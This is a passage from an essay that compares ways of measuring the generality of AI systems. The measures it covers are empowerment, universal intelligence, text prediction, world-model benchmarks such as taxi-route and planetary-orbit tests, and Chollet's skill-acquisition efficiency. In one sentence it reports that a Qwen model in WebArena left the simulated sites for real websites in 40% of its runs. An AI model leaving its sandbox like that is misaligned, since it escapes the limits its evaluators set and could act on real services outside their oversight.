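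But empowerment depends heavily on what the agent's sensors can distinguish. If the agent on the grid can sense only which row it is in, its one-step empowerment drops from 2.32 to 1.58 bits, although it moves exactly as before. For a language model, the value can be absurdly high. If a model writes 100 tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000, and then reads them back, it can produce $50{,}000^{100}$ distinguishable texts. Its empowerment is then about 1,560 bits, even if it affects nothing except its own transcript. One could exclude the transcript, but then somebody has to decide which outcomes matter, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that decision.

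### Options without competence

Empowerment also depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the interface between a body and its environment, not a score for whatever controls the body. A robot that flails at random and reaches no goal therefore has the same empowerment as a skilled robot with the same body and sensors.

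Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the agent's actual behaviour instead of the maximum. Their "effective empowerment" is the average information that the agent's chosen action carries about the state of the environment a random number of steps later. To estimate it from text, they train a network to represent descriptions with the same meaning similarly, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". In a small grid world with varied wording, the typical error of their estimates was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that treats every new wording as a new state.

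Their experiments used language models from 2024 and 2025. On three of the four sites in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, models with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The measure also picked up moments when new options opened. When Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration page, typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average and invalid attempts scored −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can be.)

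The difference between having options and being competent is clearer in the cases where the correlation failed. On the shopping site, higher empowerment didn't go with higher reward, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. On the Reddit tasks, one Qwen model did badly but had fairly high empowerment because it left the simulation for real websites in 40% of its runs. In a test of retail customer service, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands and got different error messages back, which the method counted as influence.

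Another limitation of effective empowerment is that an agent that always takes the same action in the same state scores zero, however well it does, because the outcome can't reveal anything new about its action. Song and colleagues largely avoid this by giving agents many different goals. An agent that moves at random on the open grid, however, gets the full 2.32 bits over a single step. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones, and that the measure leaves out indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. That omission matters for language models, since much of what they can do with text is influence people.

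The obvious remedy is to bring goals back in. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with an existing measure of this kind. Their setting is a person sharing an environment with a robot, but the measure could apply to any agent. For each goal $g$ on a list, $C_g$ is the probability that the agent would reach $g$ if it tried. The agent's power is then

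$$P = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$, which is at least 1, determines how much reliability matters compared with breadth. Suppose one agent is certain to reach one of four goals and can't reach the others, while a second agent has an even chance of reaching each of the four. The first agent scores 0 whatever the value of $\zeta$. The second scores 1 if $\zeta$ is 1, 0 if it is 2, and −1 if it is 3. So even with an agreed list of goals, the ranking depends on how one weighs many uncertain successes against a few reliable ones.

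A person might have four buttons that each open a different door. If an electrician secretly rewires the buttons so that each opens the wrong door, the person's empowerment stays at 2 bits, because the buttons still control all four doors. But the probability of opening the intended door is 0 until the person works out the new wiring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result, that relabelling outcomes can reduce every chance of success to zero without changing how much an observer could learn about the person's goal.

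### Universal intelligence

A measure based on goals still needs a list of goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing one by including every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Each environment $\mu$ is a rule that determines, possibly with some randomness, what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits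 longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

Unlike empowerment, this measure takes success into account. Acting at random rarely earns much reward, however many outcomes it could produce. Breadth also raises the sum to some extent, because a chess program can expect little reward in environments unlike chess.

But the weights can give a narrow agent a higher score than a broad one. An agent that succeeds completely in one environment with a 5-bit program, and earns nothing elsewhere, scores 1/32, or about 0.031. An agent that succeeds completely in a thousand environments with 20-bit programs, and earns nothing elsewhere, scores only about 0.001. The agent and the environment also take turns, so being slow doesn't lower an agent's score. The measure therefore omits the real-time condition that made the mouse look general.

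Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever without producing an answer. Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. For the same reason, nobody can build AIXI, the idealised agent that would get the highest score. One can approximate the measure with a finite sample of environments, but the ranking may then depend on the sample. It can also depend on the reference computer, because program lengths differ from one computer to another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any way of weighting environments has equally plausible alternatives therefore applies here too.

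### Agency, autonomy and generality

Critics can object that the action view mistakes agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through action, for generality. They can draw on Aguirre's distinction between autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In March 2025, he described general AI as mostly tool-like because it generally didn't act on its own. By these definitions, the mouse may have more autonomy than a chatbot, rather than more generality. It looks for food without instructions, while a chatbot waits for a prompt. Letting the same model work unsupervised for hours increases its autonomy but not the range of subjects it can deal with.

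Defenders of the action view can reply that they aren't measuring autonomy. A thermostat can run for years without supervision, but it can only turn a heater on or off. A trainee surgeon may know dozens of procedures but be allowed to perform them only under supervision. Defenders can also point to the abilities that Aguirre thought AI agents still needed. Under generality, he lists flexible problem-solving, embodied intelligence and the processing of several senses, which he says people do in real time. His own idea of generality therefore includes some of what makes a mouse seem general.

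Tools are a harder problem for defenders of this measure, because a browser widens a language model's range of actions without changing the model. They can reply that the model and browser together form a more general system than the model alone. This is consistent, but it makes generality depend partly on equipment, and it implies that a person with an arm in a cast is less general until the arm heals.

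To avoid this, a defender could count the actions a system could take through any interface somebody might give it. A language model would then get credit for a browser before anyone connected one, while a mouse, which couldn't use one, would get none. But whether a system can use an interface depends on how well it predicts the effects of its actions, or how quickly it can learn them, so the count would no longer measure range of action alone.

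## Measuring generality by the quality of prediction

If a system can use a new interface only when it can predict what its actions will do there, prediction may be a better measure of generality than action. People who take this view can argue that a language model is already very general:

1. To predict text well, a system has to model whatever produced the text.
2. Nearly everything people deal with leaves traces in text.
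3. A system that predicts text well enough therefore models nearly everything people deal with.
4. A system that models nearly everything is general, even if it never acts.

Knowing something about cooking makes it easier to predict the last line of a recipe, and the same goes for software and bug reports. Some text describes what somebody did and then what happened, so a model trained on it learns to predict the outcomes of actions. Zhu suggests that next-token prediction on varied enough data may in this way produce a mixture of models of actions, dynamics and interactions, although training on records of interaction can further improve predictions of consequences.

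The premise about traces in text is weaker for things that everyone does without words, such as keeping one's balance, and for facts that no book records, such as how far a particular mouse can jump. The conclusion should probably be limited to the parts of the world that people write about, which is still a great deal. The rest of the argument depends on what predicting "well enough" means.

### Scoring predictions

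The usual measure of a prediction is the logarithmic score. If a system gave probability $p$ to what actually happened, its cost in bits is

$$\text{cost} = -\log_2 p$$

A forecaster's log loss is 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, 3 bits if it gave 0.125, and 0 bits if it gave 1. The losses of successive predictions add up. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to a grey sky and, if the sky is grey, 0.25 to wet ground. If both happen, the losses are 1 bit and 2 bits. The probability it gave to both together is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which gives the same total loss of 3 bits. Similarly, the loss on a page of text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and pre-training adjusts a language model to lower that loss.

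If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains why a simpler reward doesn't work. Suppose the sky is blue on 8 days out of 10, and a forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to the truth. An honest forecast of 0.8 earns 0.68 on average, while a claim of certainty earns 0.80. (The page gives 0.64 for the honest forecast, which leaves out the reward on the other two days.) The logarithmic score removes the incentive to exaggerate:

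| Probability given to blue | Average reward under the simple rule | Average logarithmic cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.80 | infinite |

According to the same page, prediction is easier to grade objectively than "steering", which is its term for bringing about chosen outcomes. Two excellent predictors with the same information will tend to agree, while two excellent generals may want opposite outcomes because they are fighting for opposite sides. Measuring generality by prediction therefore has an advantage over measures that need a list of goals.

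Measuring generality by prediction requires choosing what the system should predict. Imagine a test in which 99% of the text is about everyday subjects and 1% is about chemistry. One model needs 2 bits per token on both. Another needs 1.9 bits on everyday text and 8 bits on chemistry. The second model has the better average, 1.96 bits against 2, although it predicts chemistry much worse. Giving every subject equal weight would reverse the ranking, but the result would then depend on how the text is divided into subjects. The logarithmic score measures how well a system predicts a particular text, so it measures breadth only if that text covers a suitable range of subjects in suitable proportions.

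### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that needs no such choice of subject. It starts with every program that could be producing the observations and drops each one that contradicts what it has seen. It then predicts the next symbol from the programs that remain, giving more weight to shorter ones:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

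Here $x$ is the sequence so far, $b$ is a possible next symbol, $U$ is a reference computer, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor assigns a probability of about 0.999 to the next symbol being 0. If the next symbol is 1, the predictor's log loss on it is about 10 bits. But that symbol also rules out the shorter program, so the predictor makes no further mistakes.

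More generally, suppose any computable process generates the data. Over all time, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of a predictor that used the true process from the start by at most roughly the length of the shortest program for that process.

Solomonoff induction therefore works in every world that a computer could simulate, but it only predicts and never acts. AIXI, the ideal agent for Legg and Hutter's measure, adds a choice of actions to it. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, for the same reason that nobody can build AIXI. It is also a slightly awkward ideal for the prediction view, because it starts with no specific information about chemistry or mice. Its generality lies in how quickly its predictions improve with data in any computable world, which is closer to an ability to learn than to a large stock of good predictions.

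### Predicting an author and being one

People often doubt that a system trained on human writing could become more capable than the writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) answers that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models.)

One of its examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Someone writing the line "8,633, 89, 97" can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor is given 8,633 and has to factor it. If it can't, and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the next number is about 4.4 bits. If it can, its loss is at most 1 bit, because the only uncertainty is which prime comes first. With large enough primes, factoring the product becomes practically impossible, although multiplying them is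 still easy.

Predicting ordinary text can require knowledge that the writer didn't need. To predict the results section of a paper, a predictor has to anticipate the outcome of an experiment that the scientist ran before writing. It also predicts spelling mistakes better if it knows which ones a person tends to make, even if that person is unaware of them. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

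In the discussion below the essay, a critic agrees that the task doesn't stop at human level but rejects the comparison with being human, because brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. We also can't infer what a limited system will learn from a task just by knowing how hard the task is. For example, some people try to predict lottery numbers, but we learn very little about their abilities from that.

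Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve the task that developers set for GPT, so nothing in the task keeps a model at human level. The criticism doesn't refute this claim, but the claim doesn't show that a model will exceed human level. A model that can't factor large numbers will learn to spread its probability over the possible answers, which leaves it with a higher prediction error.

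The essay arguably makes a stronger case for breadth than for depth. The same critic describes GPT-4 as superhuman in width because its task is to model the writing of all humanity, which no single person could do. To predict text by both a plumber and a tax lawyer, a model needs some knowledge of each trade, even if it knows less than either person does.

### Does human text set a ceiling?

A related objection is that text depends on what its writers noticed and understood, while the sights, sounds and smells that animals predict come directly from the physical world. On this view, a text predictor will improve more and more slowly as it approaches the level of the best writers, but a predictor of sensory data has no such limit.

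Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models can predict what a person would say, but this differs from predicting what will happen. An animal finds out whether its expectation was right and adjusts, but in Sutton's view a language model in use gets no comparable correction from the world.

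Yudkowsky's examples answer part of this. A newspaper's report of an earthquake depends on the earthquake as well as on the journalist, so text contains information that no writer could have worked out in advance. Mice predict the physical world directly but haven't discovered the law of gravity, so access to physical data doesn't guarantee insight. The source of the data limits what a system can learn, and how much of that it learns depends on its design and size.

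Another reply is that developers no longer train language models on human text alone. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, even if no programmer would have thought of that code. AlphaZero surpassed human players without studying any human games. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, and a mathematical proof is easier to check than advice about a personal decision.

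I think this second reply is right about language models but somewhat weakens the prediction view. Trial and error rewards outputs that succeed, so it trains a policy. If models need this training to surpass human writers, some of their ability comes from acting and seeing what works rather than from predicting text.

The claim of diminishing returns dates from late 2024, when press reports said that larger pre-trained models, including one that OpenAI called Orion, had improved less than expected. Results from 2026 don't show language models as a whole levelling off. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from a general-capability index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, scores 12 and Claude Opus 5, from 2026, scores 45. That gap exaggerates a year's progress, because gpt-oss-120b was not the best model of its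 time. The scores also don't separate the gain due to text prediction from the gain due to trial and error. They are therefore compatible with a ceiling on pre-training alone, but they make it much harder to argue that systems that start from pre-training have reached one.

### Taxi routes without a map

The argument for text predictors also assumes that good predictions require a good model of whatever produced the data. In an early test of this assumption, published in 2023, Kenneth Li's team trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks predicted legal moves well, and a probe, a simple model used to read information from a network's internal activity, could recover much of the board position.

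*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which always identifies exactly which next tokens are legal has recovered the rules of its world completely. It also shows that being almost always right does not guarantee that a model has recovered much of those rules. In its example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and the game ends when every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

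Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned routes across a map of 4,580 intersections into lists of directions such as "north" and "east", then trained transformers to predict the next direction. One model learned from the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off points, another from random walks around the city, and a third from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths.

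All of these models looked excellent on the standard tests. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection alike, since the legal ways to continue are identical if both routes have the same destination. They also tested whether the model distinguishes intersections where the legal continuations differ, and they forced some models off their chosen route.

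| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Finds the continuations that tell two places apart | 20% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Completes a valid route, random detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
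| Completes a valid route, random detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |

When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the directions produced by the random-walk model, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map reconstructed from those directions looked much more like Manhattan.

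The random walks provided far more training data, but also more kinds of journey, including many that no sensible driver would make. The pattern was similar in Othello, where a model trained on artificial games handled forced detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most positions, so their games contain less evidence of the rules.

These were small models that learned a single kind of sequence, so they are limited evidence about large language models. The paper also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. That result is old, but it shows that the problem isn't confined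 to models trained on taxi routes.

### Planets without gravity

Planetary motion allows a more direct test of the ceiling argument, because the data come from the laws of physics rather than from human writers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for.)

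A system that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict gravitational forces, since masses and distances determine them. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. It predicted the force poorly at other points along the orbits. They then searched for a formula that described its predictions of the force's strength in each of five groups of solar systems. The five formulas were all different, none was Newton's law, and three left out distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

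The paper also returned to Othello, this time training a network to draw the board. The network often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the real one. It had learned the distinctions it needed for its original task, but not all of the others.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the failure depended partly on the design of the model. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network received.

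When the network saw only two past positions, a probe could read the gravitational force from its internal representations almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. The network seemed to fit a curve to the whole orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits have that shape.

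The curve-fitting network also predicted better, because an error in one position affects a curve through 100 points less than a force calculated from two. Ranking by prediction would therefore place it above the network with a law of gravity. Unlike an ellipse, however, a law of force can be used to predict what would happen if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues suspect that only models of the underlying mechanism can handle radically new situations, but they did not test this.

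The curve-fitting network may still have a world model, since an ellipse is a good model of an undisturbed orbit. But the experiments show that we can't infer from a model's score on familiar data which other questions it could answer. Anyone who measures generality by prediction should therefore also test predictions about changed conditions, such as closed streets or new forces.

### Exploring first and answering later

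*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest for testing world-model learning. A person or an AI system explores an unfamiliar environment without any reward and can restart it at any time. The tester then changes something about the environment and sets a task that requires understanding how the environment works.

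Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the procedure to 43 small worlds on coloured grids, some based on plant growth or strategy games. Each world comes with three tasks, for 129 in total. In the first, the participant watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses which of six images belongs in the last gap. In the second, the participant has to notice when a rule of the world has changed. In the third, the participant has to bring part of the grid into a target pattern.

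Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on every type of task. They also restarted the world and waited more often than the models did. Each of these made up about 12.5% of people's actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result.

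The comparison favours people in one respect, because the "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt. But the worlds kept moving while people explored them, and the models had no time limit. The models are also out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

Later work supports the finding about exploration. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that language models explore too little in three interactive tasks and settle on a solution too early. Running several attempts in parallel or summarising progress from time to time improved their results.

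*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Both people and language models guessed some rules before seeing them in action, by analogy with familiar things. People relied more often on descriptions that left out exact details. After grasping the main rules, people took an average of 95.1 further actions to finish a level, compared with 49.2 for language models with supporting software. A precise model may save actions, but people can evidently finish levels without one.

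### Forecasts, hidden facts and interventions

*CivWorldBench* tests forecasting separately from other uses of a world model. Li and colleagues gave eleven language models written reports from 475 worlds in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. The models had to forecast quantities and events, infer hidden facts such as which civilisation was most aggressive, and predict what would follow from a change to the game, such as an addition to a treasury.

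The researchers could save a game and run it with and without a change, so they knew the change's actual effect. They scored predictions of the effect's size so that a perfect prediction gets 1 and a prediction of no effect gets 0. If a change adds 10 gold and a model predicts 30, the score is −1.

| Model | Forecasting quantities | Inferring hidden traits | Direction of an effect | Size of an effect |
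|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

In the forecasting column, a score of 0 matches extending the current trend, and in the next two columns it matches guessing. The best forecaster, GLM-5.3, was no better than chance at inferring traits. Most models often predicted correctly whether an effect would be positive or negative, but every model's estimate of its size was less accurate than a forecast of no effect. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for sham edits with little or no effect as for real ones.

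The row with the manual makes these failures look less fundamental. The manual contained the rules of the game and regularities from 447 other worlds, but nothing about the hidden facts or futures of the worlds in the test. With it and some tools, the same GPT-5.6 Sol went from −0.60 to 0.13 on the size of effects. The model could apparently use a good description of how this world works but hadn't worked one out from the reports. (Li and colleagues tested Sol and Claude Opus 5 on only a tenth of the benchmark to save money, choosing a sample to match the whole.)

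These results are evidence against treating forecasting as a single ability that comes with a complete world model. They don't refute the prediction view, because inferring a hidden trait and predicting the effect of a change are both predictions. A defender can include both kinds of question in the measure, but the score will then depend on the weight given to each.

### Prediction in the service of control

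Some theorists deny that prediction can be separated from action. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, start from the predictive processing theory of the brain, in which an animal can reduce a prediction error by changing either its expectations or the world. If it expects to be warm and feels cold, it can move into the sun. Poth and colleagues conclude that biological intelligence is accurate prediction in the service of adaptive control, meaning the ability to keep oneself in a viable state as conditions change.

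On this account, accuracy means making predictions that help a system act well, rather than minimising error on whatever data arrive. A mouse that stayed in a dark burrow would face few surprises, but it would starve. It needs predictions that help it find food and avoid owls, and it needs to fit what it has learned to its current situation. Poth and colleagues call this fitting re-concretisation and argue that having a body makes it possible. They accept that language models make impressive abstract predictions but consider them weaker at adapting knowledge to new contexts.

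The account gives a good reason to doubt that animals evolved prediction as a separate skill, but it doesn't show that every predictor needs to control what it predicts. Astronomers forecast eclipses centuries ahead without any control over the moon. They did have to point telescopes and decide what to measure, and *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that good predictions in science often require planning and running experiments. A language model can know about eclipses because other people did that work and wrote down the results. In a world that nobody has written about, it would have to run the experiments itself.

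## Measuring generality by the ability to learn

Some researchers think that the ability to learn is what makes a system general, regardless of what it can already do or predict. A system has this ability if, for example, it can run its own experiments in a world nobody has written about. A foal can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes about a year, but the baby can go on to learn to read, weld or play the cello. Measured by ability to learn, the baby is more general, even though the foal can do more on its first day.

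One argument for the learning view is that the world keeps producing tasks that no designer foresaw. A fixed set of skills will always leave some of them out, while a system that learns can add the skills it lacks. Another argument is that skill alone is weak evidence of generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme example is a program that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough data, it could master the game without gaining anything that helps with other tasks.

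The same skill can therefore be evidence of a general ability to learn in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from its programmers.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Slightly simplified, his formula is

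$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value that people place on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the system gets that training. The other three quantities compare amounts of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

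- $P_T$, the system's priors, is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training.
- $E_{T,C}$, its experience, is the relevant new information that it receives during training.
- $GD_{T,C}$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that remains unexplained even with the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording describes the share that these explain, but his formula gives the remainder, which is what his argument needs.)

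Suppose three systems are certain to solve the same task, and that its value and required skill are both 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows how far this measure is from ordinary usage. A machine whose makers had built in the solution to every task would score 0, although most people would call it extremely general. Chollet can reply that no such machine exists, because nobody can list every task in advance. That seems right in practice, but it makes learning valuable because it is the only feasible way to cover many tasks, which isn't quite the same as saying that generality is the ability to learn.

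The score also measures breadth only indirectly. A system that scores 5 on one of five tasks and 0 on the other four has the same average as one that scores 1 on all five. Measuring generality would require choosing a range of tasks and reporting how many of them a system can learn, as well as how efficiently it learns them. Chollet accepts that the value of one range of tasks over another is subjective, and he recommends tasks that matter to humans. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly.

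Chollet's levels of generalisation are easier to apply:

- **None:** the system faces no uncertainty. A noughts-and-crosses program that has checked every possible game has nothing left to generalise to.
- **Local:** the system handles new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen.
- **Broad:** the system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators didn't foresee. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would be at this level.
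- **Extreme:** the system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met.

He uses the word "generality" only for extreme generalisation across the tasks that humans deal with. In 2019 he thought that only humans, and possibly some other species, had reached this extreme level. He also thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of the broad level.

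Whether a system has reached a given level depends on which tasks count as new. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* gives the example that hardly anyone would call driving blue cars and driving red cars separate domains, because whoever can do one can do the other. People disagree more about whether an AI that designs cars well would be close to designing aeroplanes or proving theorems. Those who believe in a single general ability expect these domains to be close, while those impressed by the narrowness of chess programs expect them to be far apart.

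Chollet's framework suggests expressing this distance as the share of the solution to task B that is still missing once you have the solution to task A. If task A is driving a blue car and task B is driving a red one, the share is close to 0. But this measure compares ideal solutions. A particular system may have learned to drive in a way that depends on the car's color, and it would then have more to learn than the share indicates.

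### Stored responses, models and learning

A system can get from an observation to an action in at least three ways. It can use a stored response, as people do when they recall that 7 × 8 is 56. It can use a model to compute a response, as most people do for 17 × 8. It can also improve the model, as people do when they learn to multiply in a number system with twelve digits instead of ten.

In the prediction view, generality lies in the model, while in the learning view it lies in the process that improves the model. The action view counts outcomes however they come about. Learning may contribute nothing to an animal's success while its surroundings stay the same, which is one reason the views can rank the same animals differently.

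A system can solve a new problem without learning anything. Someone who drops a key behind a radiator might fish it out with a magnet on a string for the first time, but they would be combining parts of an existing model, since they already knew about magnets and string. A test of learning needs a task for which the existing model is inadequate, and that is difficult to arrange for a language model that has read about almost everything.

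It is also unclear which part of an AI system does the learning. Chollet separates the "intelligent system", such as a procedure that trains neural networks to play games, from the "skill program" it produces, such as a network that plays one game. AlphaZero's training method is then the learner, and the finished chess player is its product. A language model is harder to classify, because it can pick up a new rule from a prompt, write the rule down and follow it later. The notes change how the system behaves without changing the model itself.

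### General or universal intelligence

Yann LeCun doesn't think even humans have general intelligence. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he repeated the point more bluntly in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains "are in fact extremely general".

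LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They call human generality an illusion that persists because people can't perceive their own blind spots. They summarise Hassabis and Musk's reply as the claim that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Even if this is true, they say, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

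A rule that takes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no has to cover 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are $2^{1024}$ such rules. A complete table of a rule's results takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in 16 million of the rules can have a description shorter than 1,000 bits, so for nearly all of them a learner can do little better than memorise the table.

However, the same limit applies to every brain and computer, so it is no reason to single out humans as specialised. LeCun is right that nobody is universal in practice, but one learner can still be much more general than another, as Hassabis argues.

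Chollet gives better evidence of specifically human limits. People are good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They also handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three less well, and in four hardly at all. He explains these limits by saying that evolution shaped the brain for finding its way around. They don't rule out that people can learn a great deal, especially since people can write a program to find the longest route.

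Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with a computer. This shows that human capability in chess is limited, but it doesn't show that human learning is narrow. It arguably suggests that human learning is broad, because Carlsen learned chess even though evolution never prepared anyone for it.

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning an AI that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper would measure this by how fast the AI learns new skills. It recommends building specialists, since a system that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist would. It also argues that a system with finite energy can't prepare for infinitely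 many tasks, because the energy available for each would approach zero.

That argument is a problem for a system that must master everything in advance, but a learner needs to spend energy only on the tasks it encounters. An AI that fits the paper's definition would be able to learn every human task and more, so it would be more general than any human by the learning view. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means. The rest is about design, because one process could produce many specialists, as AlphaZero's method did, without producing a single program that does everything.

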